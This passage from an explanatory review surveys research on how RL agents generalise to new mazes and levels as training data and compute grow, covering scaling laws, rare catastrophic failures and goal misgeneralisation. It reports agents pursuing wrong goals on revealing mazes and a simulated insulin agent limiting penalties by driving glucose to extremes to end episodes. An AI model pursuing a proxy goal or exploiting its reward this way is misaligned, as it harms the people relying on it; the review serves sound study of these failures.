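| Change in odds per tenfold increase | × 3.70 | × 2.83 | × 4.34 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between levels and between training runs. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a win rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If a tenfold increase in training levels multiplies those odds by 4.34, they become about 17 to 1, or a win rate of about 95%. Odds are convenient because they can keep growing as the win rate approaches 100%.

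All three agents improved with each increase in the number of training levels up to 10,000. From 10,000 to 50,000, the collector improved again, the runner hardly changed, and the killer fell from 82.3% to 68.0%. A possible explanation, according to Arimura and colleagues, is that fighting enemies is riskier than running or collecting and may take more practice to learn, while the agent visited each of the 50,000 levels less often because the training budget was the same for every set.

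With 50,000 levels, the killer also defeated fewer enemies and picked up fewer coins, so it had become worse at the game in general rather than sacrificing wins for more kills. One would expect this of an agent that needed more training. However, an unlucky training run could look the same, and the collector improved despite having just as little practice per level. Training the killer for longer on the 50,000 levels would test directly whether too little training was the cause.

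The win rates make the agents look better than they are on a single attempt. Arimura and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts at every level and counted the level as won if any succeeded. The collector won 85.5% of the levels, so it failed all ten attempts on the other 14.5%. Its failure rate on a single attempt must be at least that high, and could be much higher.

The collector's published win rate of 85.5% counts a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it can overstate the chance of winning a single attempt. If the attempts on a level are independent, the single-attempt win rate lies between 17.6% and 85.5%. It would be 17.6% if every level were equally hard for the collector, since 1 − (1 − 0.176)¹⁰ is about 85.5%. It would be 85.5% if the collector always won some levels and never won the rest. The collector therefore fails between 14.5% and 82.4% of single attempts.

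Arimura and colleagues also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, so that every style of play was possible. Levels with many enemies are probably harder than average, so the win rate across all the generator's levels would probably be higher. They also point out that they varied the number of levels without measuring how much the levels differed.

### What would it take to reach 99.9%?

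Winning 85.5% of levels is impressive for a game-playing agent but would be poor for a machine that people rely on. We can use the odds ratio to calculate how many training levels the collector would need to win 99.9% of levels if the trend continued.

At 85.5%, the odds of winning are 0.855 / 0.145, or about 5.9 to 1. At 99.9% they are 999 to 1, which is about 169 times as high. Each tenfold increase in levels multiplies the odds by 4.34, so the number of tenfold increases needed is

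log 169 / log 4.34 ≈ 3.5.

Three and a half tenfold increases multiply the number of levels by a little over 3,100, so the collector would need about 160 million levels, up from 50,000.

This calculation is not a forecast, partly because its result depends heavily on how quickly the odds of winning rise with the number of training levels. The statistical model estimates how the odds change on a given level, while 85.5% is an average over easy and hard levels, and such averages usually change more slowly. Based on the collector's overall win rates at 100 and 50,000 training levels, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.2 per tenfold increase in levels, which would put the requirement at about 1.3 billion levels. Between 10,000 and 50,000 levels, the factor was about 2.6, which would put the requirement at about 11 billion.

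An estimate of the number of mazes needed could also be far too high. In RandomMazes, the odds of success on new mazes rose by a factor of about 2.7 per tenfold increase between 1,000 and 16,000 mazes. The agent reached 99.1% success with 128,000 mazes, whereas extending that trend would have given an estimate of about 10 million. The odds rose much faster after 16,000 mazes, perhaps because the agent had by then learned a general way to search a maze, though the CoinRun study does not establish this.

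Progress then nearly stopped. RandomMazes agents reached 99.2% with 256,000 mazes and 99.4% with an unlimited supply, and none reached 99.9%. The Mario agents might hit a similar limit. If even 0.2% of the test levels are impossible to finish, no number of training levels will get an agent to 99.9%. The network might also be too small, or the observations it receives might leave out necessary information.

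The training budget would also have to grow, because each new level takes at least one episode. CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million of them in 256 million steps, or about 128 steps per level. At that rate, playing 160 million levels once each would take about 20 billion steps, around 80 times the CoinRun budget.

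## What does longer training add, and how should a fixed budget be spread over mazes?

A developer who can afford a certain number of training steps has to decide whether the agent should practise on a few mazes many times or on many mazes a few times. If episodes last L steps on average and the agent picks its training mazes evenly, then

visits per maze = T / (L × N).

With a budget of one billion steps and 1,000-step episodes, the agent plays a million episodes. It can visit each of 100 mazes 10,000 times, each of 10,000 mazes 100 times, or each of a million mazes once. Episodes usually get shorter during maze training, because an agent that has learned to find the goal finishes sooner, so the same number of steps allows more visits late in training than early on.

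The formula also applies to the CoinRun results, where each agent trained for roughly two million episodes. Agents with 100 training levels visited each level about 20,000 times, while agents with 16,000 levels visited each about 125 times. The agents with 100 levels still did far worse on new levels, so most of those 20,000 visits must have taught them very little that they could use elsewhere.

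### More steps on a few mazes

The clearest way to isolate the effect of the training budget is to keep the training mazes fixed and train for longer. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent on a single level for 30 million steps. The agent's reward on that level became stable, its reward on unseen levels stayed low, and further training made no noticeable difference. Across the paper's tasks, rewards on unseen levels rose early in training, then stopped improving or became unstable.

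A few more levels make little difference here. In a 2019 experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels of each Procgen game in a fixed order. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it finished one. An agent could in principle have met any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

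*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* reports the same pattern in runs extended to 25 million steps on three Procgen games. The extra steps raised scores on the training levels but did not measurably raise scores on new ones. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the generalisation gap was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million steps and 2.11 points after 25 million. The longer runs also used a different number of parallel games, so length may not be the only cause.

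This pattern is unsurprising, because once the agent succeeds on every training maze, it can only improve by getting faster. The fastest way through a familiar maze is to go straight to the goal without exploring, which is useless in a new maze. Extra training can therefore reward memorising the mazes more than learning to search.

A flat curve on new mazes can have other causes, though. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) left five Procgen games out of its experiments, including Heist, CoinRun and the maze game, because performance on new levels had not improved after a very short initial jump. The paper suggests that either the games were too hard or a very simple policy already did reasonably well. The second explanation is plausible for the maze game, where even a blind agent often finds the cheese.

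More steps help with a small training set if the agent has not yet mastered it. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained on random sequences of six environments. They succeeded 10% of the time with 10,000 steps per environment and averaged 63% with longer training, though that average includes versions of the sequences that the researchers had sorted by complexity. These budgets are tiny by Procgen's standards, and the agents had not finished learning.

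### More steps on many mazes

When N is large, an agent can keep learning for much longer, because it can't get a perfect score by memorizing routes. It also gets less practice on each maze, which may be one reason the Mario "killer" agent did worse with 50,000 levels than with 10,000. More training steps should then lower the failure rate on both training and new mazes.

To measure how fast this happens, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks of many sizes on three Procgen games, a one-on-one version of the computer game Dota 2, and a simple digit-labelling task. They first needed a better measure of performance than the average score. In the Procgen game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so its score rises unevenly even if it learns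 steadily.

Their solution was to measure an agent by what it would cost to train one as good. An agent's intrinsic performance, I, is the smallest amount of compute with which a network of any size in the same family reaches the same average score. Writing P for the number of weights in the network and T for the number of environment steps, they found approximately

I^(−β) = (P₀/P)^a + (T₀/T)^b,

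where P₀, T₀, a, b and β are positive constants that depend on the game. The left side shrinks as the agent improves. The first term on the right is the part of the shortfall due to a small network, and the second is the part due to short training. Training for longer shrinks only the second term, so a network of fixed size approaches a limit however long it trains.

The equation is easier to interpret for CoinRun, because an agent either gets the coin or doesn't. Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes could roughly replace I^(−β) in the equation. If a developer has chosen the best network size for their compute, the equation implies that the first term makes up a share b/(a + b) of the total. For the Procgen games, this share was between about 0.40 and 0.65. Even endless training of the same network would therefore remove only about 35% to 60% of the failure-to-success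 ratio, and the developer would need a larger network to remove the rest.

Compute is roughly proportional to P × T, and the best network size grows as compute to the power of the same fraction, b/(a + b). With 100 times more compute, an exponent of 0.40 means a network about 6 times larger and about 16 times more steps, while an exponent of 0.65 means a network about 20 times larger and about 5 times more steps. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, since they took measurements at different points of the same training runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget. They also show that using a network that needs much less compute than the simulator is usually inefficient, because most of the compute then goes to simulating steps from which a small network learns slowly.

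Even with the best division of the budget, making failures rarer takes much more compute. The failure ratio in CoinRun fell with compute to the power −0.40 in the easy version and −0.48 in the hard one, so ten times more compute divided it by about 2.5 or 3. If those trends held, reducing the average failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would take about 320 times more compute in the easy version and 120 times more in the hard one. The trend might stop before then. In Dota 2, the power law fit the strongest agents less well, and Hilton and colleagues suspect that there was a limit to the skill their networks could reach.

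The law has no term for the number of mazes, so a developer can't use it to decide how to spread T over them. It also concerns average performance. An agent's failure rate could fall from 1% to 0.1% in line with the law, and the agent could still fail every time on the remaining 0.1% of mazes, as the imaginary agent B did.

### A newer law and a forgotten skill

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether scaling laws can predict the results of larger runs. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. They compared agents on 1,024 held-out levels, counting the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings rose much more regularly with compute than the average score did.

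In both games, the best way to use 100 times more compute was to train a network that uses seven to eight times more compute per step for 13 to 14 times more steps. This gives training length a somewhat larger share than most of the 2023 estimates did. In the largest Craftax runs, agents trained for 135 billion steps and scored 54.0%. The previous best was 20.6%, by an agent trained for 4 billion steps. Both the Craftax and StarPilot agents were about 80 Elo points below the law's prediction, so the law slightly overestimated performance at this scale.

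Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of robustness because a narrow defeat on a level counts the same as a disastrous one. An agent can therefore have a high rating and still occasionally fail badly.

In Craftax, longer training also made one kind of failure more common. Agents trained with 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations were fairly good at fighting enemies but rarely entered the dungeon, which brings a larger reward. With three times more compute, agents had learned to enter the dungeon but had stopped fighting. The first level of the game doesn't require fighting, so they did better on average even though they had lost a skill that every later level requires. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the larger reward drowned out the smaller reward for fighting during training. If they are right, a developer who looks only at the average would miss the loss.

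### Billions of tasks for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In one of the largest experiments on task variety, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds, as described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Each task combined a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and rules for what happens when certain objects touch). The agent could try the same task several times in a row and had to work out any hidden rules from experience.

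One study compared a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Networks of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool. The benefit was greater for the larger of the two networks tested, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool.

An agent may overfit a pool of 200 million tasks because many of them share the same world. AdA's main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps. Each episode had one to six attempts of 75 to 300 steps, so a typical episode was perhaps 650 steps long and the run had around 150 million episodes. That is too few to visit every task even in the smaller pool. But if the episodes were spread evenly over worlds, the agent would see each world nearly 40,000 times with 4,000 worlds, compared with about 3,000 times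 with 50,000. Counting only tasks may therefore make a pool look far more varied than it is, so the visits formula should also use the number of distinct layouts.

Bauer and colleagues report the median score on 1,000 new tasks and also the 20th percentile, which shows how the agent does on tasks that are difficult for it. The larger pool especially improved that score. The 20th percentile is better evidence about failures than a mean would be, but it reflects only common weaknesses, so a failure on one task in a thousand would not affect it.

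AdA's performance also depended on how its training steps were used. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent for 25 billion steps, then started again with a fresh network of the same size that learned partly by imitating the first agent. The fresh network outperformed the first agent trained for longer, even when the first agent's 25 billion steps were added to the fresh network's total. The improvement was again larger at the 20th percentile. The researchers suspect that the first network had learned poor representations early in training, which more steps did not correct.

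AdA still failed at some tasks that people could do, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. AdA's task generator extremely rarely produces such situations, so a pool of 25 billion tasks gave the agent little practice at them.

### How often can an agent reuse a maze?

Sometimes a developer has no maze generator and mazes are expensive, for example if they are scans of real buildings. The developer then needs to know how many times it is worth training on the same maze.

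In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems. They kept the total amount of training the same and varied the amount of repetition, from many problems seen once to a small set seen up to 100 times. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly harm results on new problems, but at 100 repetitions the models clearly overfitted.

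These limits don't transfer directly to mazes. The models had already learned a lot from text before this training began, and the training algorithm sampled a group of answers on each visit to a problem. The CoinRun agents started from scratch and did well on new levels after about 125 visits to each training level. An agent with no skills will probably fail on its first visits to a maze and learn little from them, so it may need more visits.

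*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also suggests that there is no universal limit on how often data can usefully be repeated. It is a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning that fits a straight-line relationship to data. It defines an effective reuse rate, which is 8 if ten passes over 1,000 examples are as good as one pass over 8,000 fresh ones. For the first few passes, repeated data is nearly as useful as fresh data. This lasts for more passes when the dataset is larger, and it also depends on the distribution of the data. If mazes behave similarly, a developer with 10,000 of them could reuse each one more often than a developer with 100 could.

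### Other ways to spend the compute

Besides adding steps or mazes, one can add more kinds of problem. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) compared this with adding more problems, using language models trained to solve programming tasks. Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought no proportional gain, and progress stopped early with both sets.

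They then trained one group of models on 20,000 problems of a single kind, in which the model writes a program from a description and examples. Another group also got 20,000 problems, split equally among that kind and three others: predicting a program's output, finding the input that produced a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The models trained on four kinds did significantly better on mathematics problems, which neither group had practised. On programming tests, they were slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The models trained on one kind also overfitted to the easy problems and got worse at medium ones.

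In another comparison, Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 artificial problems to the 25,000 real ones without lengthening the training, so the models saw each problem fewer times. They still did better than models trained on the real problems alone, and on most programming measures they beat the models trained on 81,000 real problems. The equivalent for mazes would be to add open rooms or layouts with loops to the training set instead of more mazes from the same generator. This won't always help, because mixing kinds can cause conflicts, as Zhu and colleagues found with image-based environments.

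A developer can also change what the agent sees. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, kept Procgen's usual protocol of 200 training levels and 25 million steps but rendered the games at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. If a 25-by-25 maze fills the image, each square is about 2.6 pixels wide at the usual 64 by 64 and 4.5 at the highest resolution.

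The study compared two versions of a common network. The standard one, Impala, has separate weights for every position in its final map of the picture, so it grows quickly as the resolution rises. The other, Impoola, averages each visual feature over the whole picture, so it stays the same size. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels in most settings. On new levels, Impala reached 0.527 at best and Impoola 0.674, after training on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. The maze game and *Heist* were among the games that benefited from sharper pictures.

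Raising the image resolution from 64 by 64 to 112 by 112 pixels made training take about 2.7 times longer. Trumpp and colleagues did not test whether using the same compute for more training steps would have helped as much. That seems unlikely with only 200 levels, since the agents had nearly mastered those already. Adding levels might have achieved a similar improvement with less compute, because higher resolution helped less when agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

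### Choosing between more steps and more mazes

If a maze generator is available, the agent should normally get a new maze in every episode, since an unlimited supply requires almost no extra resources and worked best in both CoinRun and RandomMazes. Any extra compute can go into longer training. If the agent makes no progress, the mazes are probably too hard for an untrained agent, and it may be better to start with a smaller or easier set.

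With a limited set of mazes, the developer should compare the failure rates on training mazes and held-out mazes:

- If the agent still fails often on its training mazes and is improving, it needs more steps. If it has stopped improving, a larger network or a better view of the maze is worth trying first.
- If it rarely fails on its training mazes but often fails on held-out ones, it needs more mazes, and preferably more kinds of maze.
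- If the two rates are about equal and neither is falling, more steps and more mazes of the same kind will probably both disappoint.

When it is unclear whether an agent would gain more from longer training or from more mazes, two more runs can help, one with twice the steps and one with twice the mazes. It makes sense to try the run with more mazes first, because it uses no more compute than the original. That run can understate the benefit of more mazes if the agent barely had enough practice to begin with. If so, a run that doubles both will show whether the larger set needed more training time.

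## Do rare and dangerous failures disappear as mazes are added?

More training mazes usually lower the average failure rate, but an agent whose average improves a lot can still walk into lava in a few mazes. Researchers therefore have to count dangerous failures separately as they vary the training set. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2019, and their study is still the most direct test.

### Lava in a five-by-five grid

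They trained agents on up to 1,000 small lava grids and counted catastrophes on new grids. In one version of the task the agent saw the whole grid from the start, and in the other it had to uncover the grid as it moved. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Kenton and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,000 grids played those grids almost perfectly but still did not reliably avoid catastrophes on new ones.

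There are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a goal and a lava square on 25 squares, even without counting different wall layouts, so 1,000 grids cover at most about 7% of them. If a generator placed the three squares at random in an open grid, the lava would block the only shortest route in just 200 of the 13,800 placements, or about 1.4%. Ten training grids would usually include no such case, and 1,000 would include about 14. An agent could therefore learn to reach the goal almost everywhere and still have had little practice at walking around lava.

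The result doesn't show that catastrophes would persist with 10,000 or 100,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues cite the 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents trained on 10,000 mazes did almost perfectly in new empty rooms. Those rooms contained harmful objects worth −1 each, so the agents must have avoided them most of the time. But an agent could pick up a harmful object in almost one episode out of twenty and still have an average score that rounds to 2.1 out of 2.1.

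Kenton and colleagues report that two changes significantly reduced catastrophes in the lava grids without adding any grids, but did not eliminate them. One was an ensemble, which combines the estimates of separately trained networks so that a mistake by one has less influence. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained to recognise dangerous actions and stop the agent from taking them. Because these changes helped without more grids, a shortage of grids was not the only cause of the original agent's catastrophes.

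Ensembles did not help much when agents were trained on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels of a simplified CoinRun. In the lava grids, the fatal move is a step into a neighbouring square, but the danger in CoinRun is often delayed, because an agent can commit itself to a fatal jump several steps before it lands. The ensemble's uncertainty still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help.

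These training sets are small for CoinRun. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, even agents trained on 1,000 levels failed far more often on new levels than on familiar ones. The CoinRun agents of Kenton and colleagues probably still failed often too, so their results provide little evidence about the rare failures of a well-trained agent.

### Simulated patients instead of mazes

Blood glucose control is a more serious case of the same problem. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, and a large insulin overdose can cause coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate agent to run an insulin pump for each of 30 simulated patients. Every five minutes, the agent chose a new dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. It had no information about when the patient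 ate.

Each test run lasted ten simulated days. A run counted as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is very unlikely. The healthy range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Unlike real people, the simulated patients never ate sugar to correct low glucose, so the failure rates are not predictions of deaths.

A random seed set the patient's meals and the sensor noise, much as a seed sets the walls of a Procgen maze. On seven difficult patients, agents trained with a new seed at every restart failed catastrophically in 0.15% of runs. Agents trained without this variation failed in 2.05%, about 14 times as often.

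This is good evidence for variety, because the study counted catastrophes directly. But one patient, who had the highest failure rate throughout the study, accounted for much of the 2.05%. The lower figure is also rough, because the study's usual test had 300 runs per patient, or 2,100 in total, and 0.15% of that is only about three failures. The experiment also compared varied seeds with unvaried ones, so it doesn't show whether failures would keep falling as more seeds were added to an already large set.

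Fox and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the reward. The agent lost points at every step, and lost more when glucose was further from a safe level. Because an episode ended when glucose became extremely high or low, the agent could limit its losses by letting the patient reach that point quickly. A penalty of 100,000 points for ending an episode this way removed that incentive. On six patients, the penalty cut the catastrophic failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2%.

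The penalty was about 150 times the ordinary losses from running the pump forever. Those losses would total about 650 points, at a typical 6.5 points per step and with the study's discount of 0.99 per step. More varied meals would not have fixed this, because the agent had a reason to fail whatever the patient ate.

The failure rate also depended on which version of the agent the researchers kept. Performance went up and down during training, and almost half of the test runs failed with the final version. Nearly a fifth failed with the version that had the lowest average risk on a separate set of validation runs. When the researchers first discarded every version with which glucose fell below 30 mg/dL in validation, only 0.07% failed. All three results came from the same training runs, so researchers who vary N but always test the final version could easily mistake this instability for an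 effect of N.

Longer training did not always make the agents safer. It helped agents trained from scratch, whose failure rate was above 17% whenever training stopped before 50 rounds. But Fox and colleagues also took agents trained on one patient and trained them further on another. The agents' failure rate on the new patient was 0% before the further training, 0.5% after five rounds and 0.22% at the end. The researchers suggest that the extra training may have taught the agents to give insulin too aggressively.

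Most newer methods designed for safety still perform worse on new patients than on the patient they trained on. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that try to keep a measure of harm below a set limit during training, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent trained on one simulated patient and then treated nine others. With seven of the algorithms, the share of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range was about 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the new patients. The eighth kept glucose in range only 37% of the time even for the patient it trained on.

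Kwon and colleagues did not vary the number of training patients, so their results don't show how many patients would close the gap. They tested a remedy similar to the blocker in the lava grids. Their "shield" forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the agent's preferred actions and makes the agent less likely to choose those that lead to dangerous levels. In the best case, it raised the time in range by 14 percentage points. A forecast is useful here because insulin, like a jump in CoinRun, can do harm well after the decision. But the shield can help only if some of the agent's preferred actions are reasonable, and it did little for the worst agents.

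### How often would an agent meet a rare maze?

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why rare failures can survive a large increase in N. Suppose that a certain type of maze, such as one with a particular arrangement of walls around the goal, makes up a share p of the generator's mazes. Each random draw misses the type with probability 1 − p, so the chance that a training set of N mazes includes at least one example is

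1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses a type that occurs once in 100,000 mazes and an agent that trains for a million episodes, spread evenly over its training set.

| Training mazes (N) | Chance that the set includes the type | Visits to each maze | Average number of episodes on the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1 | 10 |

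With 1,000 training mazes, 99 agents out of 100 never meet the type. The remaining agent usually has one example and visits it about 1,000 times, so it may just memorise the route. With a million mazes, an agent meets about ten different examples once each. The variety gives it a better chance of learning something general, but ten visits are very little practice.

A larger N therefore makes the agent more likely to encounter this type of maze at all, but doesn't increase how much it practices on the type on average. To get more practice, the agent has to train for longer or encounter the type more often than the generator would produce it. With random sampling, the agent would need a billion episodes to get 10,000 on this type. At 100 steps each, that is 100 billion steps, about as many as DeepMind's AdA took in its main single-player run.

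The same calculation gives much better results for less rare types. If a type makes up one maze in 1,000, a training set of 10,000 mazes will almost certainly include it, and the agent will spend about 1,000 of its million episodes on it. Adding mazes should therefore remove the moderately rare failures first.

### A weak training signal

Even when the training set includes a rare type of maze, the agent gains little on average by learning to solve it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points and the agent always fails on a type that occurs once in 100,000 mazes. Learning to solve every maze of this type would raise its average score by 0.0001 points.

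The training signal from these mazes is also intermittent. In the standard Procgen setup, each round of training uses 65,536 steps, or about 655 episodes of 100 steps. A maze of this type would appear in roughly one round out of 150, in a single episode. In the other 149 rounds, the network changes in response to different mazes, and nothing specifically preserves what it learned from the rare one.

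Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider an agent that could learn a wrong goal, such as going to the top left corner instead of to the cheese, because the cheese is nearly always in that corner. The two goals require different behaviour only in the few mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

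Suppose these revealing mazes make up a share p of the training distribution, and returns are scaled between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in all the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each revealing maze, so its average return is at most p below the best possible. In practice, training only finds a policy whose average return is within some ε of the best. If p is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal is also within ε of the best, so a good average score cannot rule it out.

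The same reasoning applies to other rare failures. After training on an unlimited supply of mazes, the best RandomMazes agents succeeded in 99.4% of new ones. An agent with the same success rate could still fail every time on 600 separate types of maze, if each type made up one maze in 100,000.

The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist, not that training will produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes:

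- In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the wrong goal was to go to the corner.
- In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to go to the dish.
- In the third, the agent earned a reward for opening chests with keys. There were usually more chests than keys, and the wrong goal was to collect keys for their own sake.

The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on revealing mazes only. The standard agents trained by domain randomisation, with new mazes generated in every round, so too few training mazes could not explain their failures. In the corner and chest tasks, these agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were revealing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Much longer training made the dish agents only slightly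 more robust.

These shares are far above what most people would call rare. Over a million episodes, an agent would see about 10,000 revealing mazes at a 1% share, which was still not enough in the corner task. The agents saw plenty of these mazes but lost little reward by ignoring them.

The failures did not all disappear at once. The researchers moved the cheese around one maze while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square the same. Agents trained with a larger share of revealing mazes found the cheese in more positions. An agent trained with an intermediate share could pass a test with the cheese in one unusual position and fail with it in another.

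The thresholds of 1% and 10% depend on the task and the training method. In the dish task, for instance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish six times in the agent's observation and the cheese only once, to bias the agent towards the wrong goal. Training methods that favour mazes where the agent falls far short of the best possible score often worked with much smaller shares.

### Mazes the generator never produces

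If the generator never produces a type of maze, p is zero and the agent will never meet that type in training, whatever the values of N and T.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such cases in modified Procgen games. In their version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put it in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

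Adding more levels with the coin at the end would not have corrected this, because running to the end earns the full reward in all of them. But when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much less likely to run past it, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experiment did not test any share between zero and 2%. Levels that make up 2% of training are also 2,000 times as common as the one-in-100,000 type in the table above.

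The maze game gave similar results. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but until the region was quite large they still relied partly on location, even though many of their training mazes had the cheese outside the corner.

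An agent's training results may not show which rule it has learned. In CoinRun, the coin was next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agents might have been running to the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where an agent reached the wall, it passed through. The agents seemed to have learned to move right, which in every training level produces the same behaviour as running to the wall.

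In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether it should follow colour or shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes to investigate this choice. To make this feasible, they used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

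One hundred agents were first trained to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

The likely explanation is that the agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses the green one, it will later be attracted to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape but is mainly about colour. Against a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green line. This explanation is incomplete, since an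 agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

Which channel the agent used depended on the random seed. More training mazes of the same kind could not have changed this, because either channel works in all of them.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. This failure is rare across agents rather than across mazes. A developer who trains a single agent is unlikely to get one like this, but if they do, it may look normal on ordinary held-out mazes. Such differences between agents also make small experiments on N less reliable, because with one to three agents per training set size, a difference in behavior on unusual mazes could come from the seeds.

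The researchers acknowledge that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything general. Agents trained in richer environments might have real preferences for colour or shape.

### Can general skill cover mazes the agent has never seen?

The arithmetic above assumes that the agent must learn each type of maze separately, which could overstate the problem. A simple program that marks the squares it has visited and backtracks from dead ends can find a reachable goal in any finite maze, without needing an example of every type. If training on more mazes leads an agent to learn a rule like this, its rare failures should disappear along with its common ones, even on types the generator never produces.

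The average failure rates give this view some support. The RandomMazes agents with the largest training sets rarely failed on new mazes, so they must have learned a skill that transfers. But their results don't show whether the remaining failures are spread thinly over all mazes or concentrated in a few types of maze where the agent always fails.

The glucose study's results with varied seeds support the same view more directly. When tested on new meal schedules, agents trained on varied schedules had far fewer catastrophes, so they had apparently learned something about unexpected meals in general. They still had some catastrophes on the seven difficult patients.

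In the lava grids, agents that played almost perfectly on 1,000 training grids did not reliably avoid catastrophes on new ones. This suggests that general skill is not a complete solution with a training set that size. It is weak evidence about larger sets, because the agents may have seen too few grids to learn a general rule for avoiding lava.

The CoinRun experiment with a moved coin supports both sides. The agents' skill at running and jumping carried over to levels with the coin in a new place, which they had never seen in training, but their goal did not. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise moves and get stuck in new situations. More levels can therefore turn an agent that fails clumsily into one that competently does the wrong thing, which may be worse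 if the agent controls a machine that can do damage.

The corner and dish tasks are evidence that an unlimited supply of mazes isn't enough. But they also show that revealing mazes can be rarer in training than in the test. In the dish task, a share of about 1% in training was enough for agents to apply the right goal widely and perform well in a test made up almost entirely of revealing mazes.

Whether general skill is enough for a rare type of maze probably depends on how that type differs from ordinary mazes. If it has a longer corridor or more dead ends, the rule that works in ordinary mazes usually still works, but the agent has to follow it for longer. Training on more mazes should then help, even if none of them is of the rare type. If the cheese is away from the corner, the usual rule fails, and practice on ordinary mazes may strengthen it. Lava can cause the same problem, because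 taking the shortest route to the goal works in nearly every grid but kills the agent in the few where lava blocks that route.

The types in the goal misgeneralisation experiments were chosen to conflict with the usual rule, so the results probably exaggerate how hard it is to remove a typical rare failure. But an agent's dangerous failures may well include such conflicts, because training is least likely to remove a mistaken rule that works nearly all the time.

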